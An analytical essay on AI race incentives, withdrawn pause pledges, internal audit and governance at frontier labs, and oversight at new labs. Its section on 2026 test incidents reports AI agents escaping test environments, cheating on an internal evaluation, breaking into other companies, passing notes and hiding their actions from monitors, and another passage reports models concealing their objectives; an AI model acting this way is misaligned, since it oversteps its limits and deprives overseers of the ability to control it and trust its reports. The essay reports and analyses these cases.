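*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about how information affects a race, but it models a different kind of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn that a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop too. They can stop at any time and keep earning from the technology they already have. If each firm sees immediately when a rival stops, no firm continues past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too. If the news arrives too slowly, the firms may race until disaster strikes.

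Fudenberg and Koh's argument about stopping extends to any number of firms, provided that each firm trusts the others to be rational, which is a demanding assumption for five labs. Even with two firms, if each thinks it likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another two-firm model, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown when the hazard is low, because neither has enough to fear from racing.

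### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moved the company forward 1.5 steps, compared with one step for a safe choice, and also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

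A winner that had made unsafe choices risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 is usually considered small). They had also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would affect their choices, but it did not. The 10% treatment differed more from the other two (d = 0.32 to 0.34), but they added it later and its participants came from a different mix of countries, so this comparison is weaker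 than a randomised one.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory round-by-round analysis. In the fullest regression, a participant who had just played safe in a roughly level race had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the opponent had just played unsafe rather than safe. When both had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, so falling behind raised them.

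The effect of falling behind is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant when the regression leaves out participants' first-round choices. It also disappears or slightly reverses after a participant's own unsafe choice. The copying effect is more robust, but it shrinks to an odds ratio of about 1.3 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding more rivals. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas in the theoretical models a disaster hurts everyone.

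### What happened to the pause pledges

The models predict that a company will not keep a costly promise if its rivals have made no such promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* gives this prediction some support. It reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

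Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer citing competition after dropping a safety pledge. Its original safety framework required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, as PC Gamer quotes it. The framework had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, no longer contains the pledge to pause (Anthropic, 2026). One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

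The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists commitments that apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

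OpenAI's clause is older and narrower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. But in April 2025 OpenAI added to the framework that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. According to OpenAI (2026), the framework was still the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026.

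Axios does not report why Google DeepMind and Meta changed their pledges, so those two cases are weaker evidence about rivalry. But Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when an interviewer asked him in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so". Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

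A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons could also blame competition, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen", so it was reacting to pressure it expected, which makes its claim harder to check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless.

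The models also support only part of Anthropic's argument. In Gan's calibration, if one of three labs slows almost to a halt, the other two slow a little too, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three would cut it to 6%, so restraint by one lab achieves about a quarter of that reduction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should respond to credible restraint by slowing down. Neither result supports Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. But Gan's model holds each lab's safety effort fixed, so it leaves out part of Anthropic's worry, which is that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

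Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections when it dropped the pledge, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The company also promised to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and it can implement them at similar cost. This promise also depends on competitors, but in the opposite direction, since a rival's improvement obliges Anthropic to improve.

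### How rivalry can reward safety

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that firms in a concentrated market have less incentive to invest in quality, including privacy safeguards, because customers have fewer companies to switch to. They add that concentration could even speed up dangerous development, because a few firms earning monopoly profits can buy more compute than many firms with thin margins.

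The race models cannot capture the first of these effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only drawback of safety work is that it slows a team down, so a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on it. Real safety work also requires spending on salaries and computing time, and a monopolist may cut it to save money.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, model the argument about customers mathematically. Customers may find out that a developer has ignored safety. The developer then earns nothing in that round, and if its rival was safe, the rival gets the whole market. With the model's main settings, a firm earns more per round by being safe if the chance of exposure is above about 43% against an unsafe rival, or about 58% against a safe one. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han uses the same payoffs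 for each round but has no chance of exposure, so it leaves out the mechanism that could reward careful players.

Exposing unsafe work deters firms only if they care enough about losing ordinary sales. In one version of the race by Cimpeanu and colleagues, the final prize is worth 100 per round while the whole market is worth 4, so losing a round's customers matters little. In another version, the prize is so distant that sales matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic now have large revenues to lose, which brings them closer to the second version, but those revenues may still seem small to them if they expect the winner to dominate the entire economy.

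The effect of competition also depends on whom a failure harms. A business whose AI agent deletes the wrong files notices and can switch to a competitor's agent. That may be one reason why the two labs with the most revenue were among those whose models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. But a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon harms people who never bought it, and its customers may be satisfied until then. Competition for customers therefore gives companies a stronger reason to prevent everyday failures than to prevent catastrophes, which the pause pledges addressed.

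Reputation and scrutiny could cover some of that gap. Rivals have the skill to test each other's models and a commercial reason to publicise what they find, although they also have a reason to exaggerate. Mistral told Axios that open models are the check on a "handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Outsiders can examine open weights more thoroughly, but Mistral has an interest in saying so, and it had the lowest score in the AI Safety Index. Public comparisons may also put some pressure on companies. Max Tegmark says the index is already affecting discussions inside companies, but he chairs the institute behind it and is not a neutral judge.

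OpenAI and Anthropic lead on safety practice while competing fiercely with each other, so rivalry does not make every company neglect safety. They might do even better with less competition, but no frontier lab is without rivals to serve as a comparison.

### Liability, regulators and repeated releases

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no courts. A disaster costs the team that caused it exactly as much as it costs everyone else. Suppose instead that the winner of the no-information race also has to pay a penalty L after a disaster, measured in the same units as the prize. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

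s = (L + (1 + L)µ/n)/(e + L), up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 1 and µ = 1, a penalty equal to the prize lowers the risk from 80% to 30% for five teams and from 90% to 40% for ten. With that penalty, the risk never rises above 50%, however many teams join. A credible penalty can therefore offset much of the effect of having many rivals, but it is hard to collect. No company can pay more than it owns, and a new one has little money or reputation to lose. After a catastrophe on the scale these models consider, there may also be no court to sue in, so liability should work best for accidents that are serious but survivable.

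Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out regulators. If a regulator set a minimum safety level for every team, it would directly cap the risk in the model, where safety is a single number. In practice, a regulator can require tests and staff more easily than a given level of safety, and companies may respond by speeding up other work. When Gan raises the share of compute that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen further if capability research had stayed at 50%.

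Armstrong and colleagues' model describes a single race with one winner, but real labs release new models every few months. A company that cuts corners on one release may lose customers or staff, or lose a lawsuit, before the next, and its engineers can learn from failures that fall short of disaster. But each release also brings a deadline, which gives managers another reason to shorten the tests. Of the studies described here, the experiment comes closest to this situation. Players who saw an opponent cut a corner were more likely to cut one themselves in the next round.

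## How size changes a company's oversight of itself

A manager facing a release deadline can shorten the tests only if nobody else in the company can refuse. Internal oversight needs people who test the model, people who check whether the tests were good enough, and someone with the authority to stop the release. A large company can easily afford the testers and the people who check their work, but money does much less to ensure that someone can overrule the chief executive.

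### The three lines

Banks and other regulated companies often divide this work according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three-lines model. The first line is the operating teams, which build and sell the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second is a risk function, whose specialists set rules and challenge the operating teams' judgement. The third is internal audit, which examines whether everyone else's controls work and reports to the board so that executives can't filter its findings. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the model to AI companies. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for the third line because dangerous capabilities can arise undetected and frontier developers don't seem to follow best practice in risk governance.

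Suppose engineers test whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen and conclude that it can't. The risk team might ask whether the testers gave the model enough time and the right tools, and send the result back. Internal auditors might look at the last ten releases and find that the risk team had never sent a result back, or that two models were released before its questions were answered.

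OpenAI's published structure matches most of this model. The table draws on the company's Preparedness Framework and its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to approve its conversion into a more conventional company.

| Role | Closest match at OpenAI | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | Research, product and safety staff who build and test models | Report results and propose safeguards |
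| Risk function | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | Reviews the evidence and recommends a decision |
| Management | Chief executive or a delegate | Makes the decision and can reject the recommendation |
| Internal audit | No clear match | None |
| Board | Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt the release |

A board committee is supposed to receive an audit team's findings. Without that team, it has to rely heavily on what executives tell it, although OpenAI now also has outside evaluators working inside the company. Most developers have the same gap. Of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, seven got 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%.

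*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes separate reviews of individual models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Ordinary IT and security auditors, rather than machine learning experts, could do part of this work. But Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise ineffective practices.

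A company of 30 people can hardly separate the people who test a model and approve its release from those who build it and raise money. The engineer who trained the model may be the only person who knows how to test it, and the founder who approves the release may have promised investors a date. The ability to separate these roles is one of the clearest advantages of size, because it requires a minimum number of people, whatever the company's budget.

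### Why checks cost a large company less

Much of a company's internal oversight costs about the same however many customers it has. A biologist needs as much time to design a test for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Other checks, such as monitoring customers' requests for misuse, cost more as the number of customers grows. The fixed costs, like the cost of training a model, take a smaller share of revenue as a company grows.

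The following illustrative example assumes that a safety programme has a fixed cost of $20 million a year, which might pay for 35 specialists at $400,000 each, $5 million of computing time and $1 million of outside advice. It also assumes that monitoring costs another 0.5% of revenue. The last row assumes that delaying a release by four weeks costs a company 5% of its revenue for those four weeks.

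| | Company with $20 billion in revenue | Company with $50 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety programme | $20 million (0.1%) | $20 million (40%) |
| Monitoring | $100 million (0.5%) | $0.25 million (0.5%) |
| Total | $120 million (0.6%) | $20.25 million (40.5%) |
| One four-week delay | $77 million (0.4%) | $0.19 million (0.4%) |

The smaller company can't run the same programme. It might hire outside testers for a few weeks or build on a model that someone else has tested. Otherwise, it will test less.

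A delay costs both companies the same share of revenue, but the larger company loses far more money. A safety reviewer there who asks for a delay is asking colleagues to give up $77 million, nearly four times the annual cost of the fixed programme. Because following the reviewers' advice may cost the company much more than employing them, a large safety budget is poor evidence that anyone can stop a launch.

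The largest labs are now larger than the $20 billion company. Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, the fixed programme would take 0.03% of its annual revenue. The $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter would pay for the programme for 250 years.

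Figures on safety staff are scarce, mostly old and hard to compare. Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI at the end of 2023, less than 0.2% of its workforce of about 221,000, and many of them also had other duties. In August 2024, Fortune reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the number of OpenAI staff working on the risks of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Sixteen people is a small team for OpenAI, but it would be about a third of the staff at a company of 50. The fall happened while OpenAI was growing quickly, so its safety staff did not grow in step with its revenue.

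### Founders, boards and trusts

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but needed the support of the staff and the main investor to make the decision last. A board needs that support more as the company's value grows, because employees with valuable shares have more to lose from a crisis. It is less clear that a useful safety check failed, because the directors never explained publicly in detail what Altman had done.

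The 2025 agreement gave the Safety and Security Committee a firmer legal position, but the agreement may not be permanent. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

Anthropic has a more elaborate arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as a body of five "financially disinterested" members, elects some of the directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17 shortly before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange,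 describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
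| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Those figures imply that there are around 17 billion shares and that the seven founders own roughly 10% of them. A majority of the seven decides how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the votes, so four people with about 6% of the shares can settle a general vote. If the founders can't agree, their votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

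The trust cannot veto a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can choose directors, who supervise the chief executive, whose staff decide what to release. That power could change the company's direction over a year or two, but it is far too slow to stop a launch planned for next week. The board is also not fully separate from the managers it supervises. Its chair, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and her brother Dario, the chief executive, is a director.

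In the trust's original design, a supermajority of stockholders could also overrule it, and the required majority was to grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under the 2026 structure, the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and the fifth seat is empty.

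Founder control is common in technology. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares at Meta, and Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control could help or harm safety, because founders who can't lose a vote are free to delay a profitable model even if investors object, or to release one that their safety advisers oppose. Shareholders would not necessarily choose better, since many want faster growth, but founder control makes oversight depend unusually heavily on a few people's judgement.

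Executives can also weaken a check by reorganising it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team researching how to control very advanced AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group that builds its generative AI products.

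There is a reasonable case for moving safety specialists into engineering teams. Specialists who sit with engineers can find problems while they are still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may see the AI model only days before launch. In the three-lines model, the move strengthens the operating teams and weakens the risk function. The specialists now report to the manager who has to meet the launch date, so the company needs someone else to challenge their conclusions.

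### Use inside the company before release

Employees often start using a model well before the public does. At a September 2026 briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and could be running with their cyber safeguards off. Chan added that the evaluations labs publish may not reflect where they have used the model. A published result can therefore be accurate but leave out some of the riskiest use.

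To learn the worst a model could do, testers have to remove the filters that make it refuse. Everything around the model then matters more, including the barrier between the test and the outside world. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model can cause harm without reaching a customer, and they want auditors to examine internal use and how a company makes safety decisions.

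Large labs probably have more reason than small ones to worry about relying on their own models, because they use them more heavily. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that misaligned behavior, meaning behavior the developer did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems and the training of future models. If a model helps write the tests for its successor, the people checking the successor rely partly on a system they also need to check.

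### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the four developers with the most compute, all got into real companies' systems during tests.

OpenAI's lapse lasted the longest of those with a published history. Its models escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation, attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and also breached a second company. Gioino reports that the agents had been passing notes to each other for months beforehand. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. In September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

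Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its AI models. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The Claude models that got into three companies' systems were running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

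CNN reported that an AI model from Meta hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

All four companies could afford better checks. Isolating and monitoring a test environment are fairly ordinary engineering tasks, and a few more engineers would have cost these companies almost nothing. Anthropic might have caught its misconfiguration if it had required a second team to confirm the isolation before every test. At OpenAI, the monitoring was meant to be the second check, and it missed the problem.

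These incidents are weaker evidence that large companies are worse at this than small ones. The four labs have some of the most capable models and run many tests, so they have more chances for something to go wrong. Nobody has published the number of tests, so no one can calculate an incident rate. A smaller developer might have the same weakness but a less capable model, or keep such poor records that it never noticed a break-in.

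Some internal checks worked after the fact. OpenAI stopped training, and OpenAI and Anthropic both investigated and published reports. But Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", and his colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done. Companies that run thousands of agents can't have people read every record, so larger labs depend more on these tools.

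### How employees raise concerns

When formal checks fail, an employee may be the only person who knows about a problem and is willing to report it. A large lab can offer an anonymous hotline, a written policy and several people to approach besides the employee's manager. At a small company, the employee can probably talk to the founder the same day, which may be the quickest safety check. But the employee may have nobody else to tell if the founder is the problem.

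Anonymity also depends on how many people could have made a report. If 300 people have seen a worrying test result, any of them could have reported it. At a start-up where only two people run the tests, the founder will have a good idea who complained, even if the form has no name on it.

The law adds to this difference. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers of any size to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who reported every month and share reports with directors every quarter. Employees who don't work on these risks have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. This is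 a serious limit because an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. The act doesn't cover application start-ups that train no frontier model. The European Union requires internal reporting channels at much smaller companies, starting at 50 workers.

Large companies can also use shares to keep former employees quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice and told former employees it would not enforce the agreements. Such a threat works best at a valuable private company, where the shares may be worth millions and the employer controls when anyone can sell them. A start-up can make the same threat, but its shares may be worth nothing. Once a company has listed and any lock-up period has ended,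 employees can sell their vested shares on the open market, which should make them harder to pressure.

### What a stock-market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the risks that matter to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. A safety claim in a prospectus therefore has more legal weight than the same claim in a blog post. US law also protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, so an employee who knows that such a claim is false may be protected in reporting it even without a law specific to AI.

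Anthropic's filing contains information that companies rarely volunteer. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan. Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

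Anthropic had to update its disclosures as events changed. In a November 2 amendment, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo reports. In a November 10 amendment, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A private company could have waited longer to tell the public, or told only its own board.

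But a prospectus covers only part of what an overseer would want to know. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for investors, and harm to other people matters to them mainly if it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Nobody outside the company has to test the filing's claims, and the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

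Shareholders alarmed by the warnings can sell their shares, or sue if a statement turns out to be false, but they can't outvote the founders. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors, though it still needs an independent audit committee.

Google's parent Alphabet has been publicly traded since 2004 and Meta since 2012. Both have long had audit committees and disclosed their risks every year, but models from both still got into other companies' systems in 2026. In companies that large, a faulty test environment may be too minor to report to investors unless it does serious damage.

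## How new companies form and what oversight they start with

A new AI company starts without the audit committees and reporting routines that Alphabet and Meta have built up over years, even if it has raised a billion dollars. Its founders decide which checks to set up while they are also hiring, looking for investors and training a first model. Many of these companies last only a few years before a larger one buys them or hires away their leaders, and the checks they set up may not continue afterward.

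### Leaving a large lab

Founders of new labs often come from older ones. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with it about safety. One of them, Daniela Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later, and Leike went to Anthropic.

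When employees leave an AI company to start another, confidentiality agreements keep them from taking test results, incident reports and unpublished policies. A founder may therefore know how to test for a dangerous capability but have no past results to compare with. The old company also loses some of the people most likely to object to a risky release.

Founders can also leave a company because its safety checks blocked their product. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google had declined to release a chatbot Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built there, partly because executives thought it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which was not bound by Google's decision and opened its own chatbots to the public the following year.

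### Raising money before there is a product

New labs can raise large sums on their founders' reputations. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised $1 billion when it had ten employees. Reflection AI, which two Google DeepMind researchers founded in early 2024, launched publicly in March 2025 with $130 million, according to a timeline by the forecasting company FutureSearch. It raised another $2 billion that October and roughly $2.5 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new investment. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, its announcement of the $2 billion, the company pointed to its team and training software. It released its first large language model a year later.

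A newly founded AI company has no customers to lose and no model for outsiders to test. Investors are the main outsiders with power over it, usually through board seats.

Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor, describes in *Startup Governance* (2019) how founders, investors, executives and employees in a start-up hold overlapping roles and conflicting financial claims. These conflicts multiply as the company raises money from more people, which helps explain why start-up boards sometimes fail to monitor the company well. Investors have good reason to watch for overspending, fraud or anything else that would lower the price at which they can sell their shares, but much less reason to watch for harm to people outside the company.

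Suppose a start-up can spend a year on safety work and then sell for a guaranteed $200 million, or launch now with a 10% chance of being worth $5 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Investors prefer launching now because it is worth $500 million on average. If each failure also does $400 million of damage to outsiders, the expected damage is $360 million, and launching now is worth only $140 million to society. But investors can lose no more than they put in, so they can ignore most of that damage. Gambles like this one are routine for a venture fund, which expects most of its companies to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses.

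Some founders keep control of their companies instead of giving it to investors. Journalists reported in 2025 that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had a board vote at her new lab, Thinking Machines, that outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. She could use that vote to protect a delay made for safety reasons or to prevent one, as Anthropic's founders could with theirs.

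### What the new labs have published

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). These are the same twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored. SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI were not among them, nor was Periodic Labs, a well-funded lab founded in 2025 to automate materials science.

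A company missing from the list may have a framework that it keeps private, or it may have nothing to apply one to yet. SSI, for example, had not released a model by then. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, about two and a half years after its founding and six months after it released Claude to the public.

Two of the new labs have since released models and published something about their safety.

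Thinking Machines released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it tested them. Its own staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and misuse. Four outside organisations had early access and tested for different problems, from child safety to sabotage. The company also trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove a model's tendency to refuse. Even these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models.

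That is fairly good coverage for a company's first models, but the company calls its approach "not a complete release standard". It hasn't decided what evidence would justify wider access or what should halt a release, and it plans a more detailed framework covering both. It also doesn't name anyone who can stop a release.

Thinking Machines released the models because they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable test for one release, since an attacker could download an existing model instead. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, which each developer might consider immaterial, the total increase would be 63%. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

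Reflection AI appears to have gone further, at least in what it says. In a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff*, the company says it has published an "Open Safety Framework" and a safety report on its first model, Beam. The company also mentions testing by outside evaluators and government institutes before release. But a job advert is weak evidence of what the framework commits the company to.

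A single role in Reflection AI's advert includes improving the model's safety training, building its safeguards, testing it for dangerous capabilities and confirming that it meets the company's risk thresholds. In an advert from before Beam's release, Reflection AI called its safety lead a "critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases". Someone who both builds the safeguards and approves them combines the operating and risk roles that the three-lines model separates. Reflection AI may split these duties once it has hired more people.

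Releasing weights also limits what the company can do afterwards. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for anyone who downloads its models, but the company can't take the weights back or see how people use them. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection AI released tools for measuring how customisation changes Beam's guardrails, but users can ignore them.

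SSI has made the most ambitious promise but given the least detail about it. In its June 2024 launch statement, SSI said it would keep safety ahead of capabilities and that its business model would leave it "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". If SSI doesn't sell a product, it has no launch date to meet, which removes one of the main reasons for cutting tests short. But it also has no users, customers or outside researchers who might discover a problem.

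A young lab does not have to write a full framework at once. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, who begin with inexpensive preliminary tests and add stricter measures as their models become more capable. Magic, a small coding start-up, is one of the twelve companies on METR's list, so lack of staff does not fully explain why other new labs published nothing. Magic scored low in the SaferAI comparison, however, which suggests that a good framework is much harder to produce.

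### Why lighter scrutiny makes it easier to enter the market

New companies may benefit commercially from weaker oversight. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) model a market in which an established company faces a stricter safety limit than a new one because regulators and the public watch the established company more closely.

Each company has a set of training examples. It labels a share α of them with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest answer, then fits a simple statistical model to them. With unlimited data, the model's answers are a weighted average of the two. Its performance loss, meaning its distance from the most useful answers, is (1 − α)²L, and its safety loss is α²L, where L measures how much the useful and safe answers differ.

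The incumbent's reputation suffers if its safety loss exceeds a limit τ. The incumbent therefore picks the largest α that keeps the loss within this limit, which is √(τ/L), and its performance loss is (√L − √τ)². More data can't reduce this performance loss, because the safety labels cause it.

Suppose the entrant has no safety limit. It can label every example for usefulness, so its only handicap is a shortage of data. Its loss falls in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is the number of examples and ν is how quickly data improves the model. Ignoring constant factors, it matches the incumbent when

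N = (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν).

This number is finite, so the entrant can catch up even if the incumbent has unlimited data. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from earlier measurements of language models. The values in the table come from their formula with L = 1.

| Share of data the incumbent labels for safety | Incumbent's performance loss | Data the entrant needs, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
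| 10% | 0.01 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 1.7% |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.16% |

The effect is so steep because ν is small. An entrant needs vast amounts of data for the last small improvement in performance, so it needs far less data if it can stop slightly earlier.

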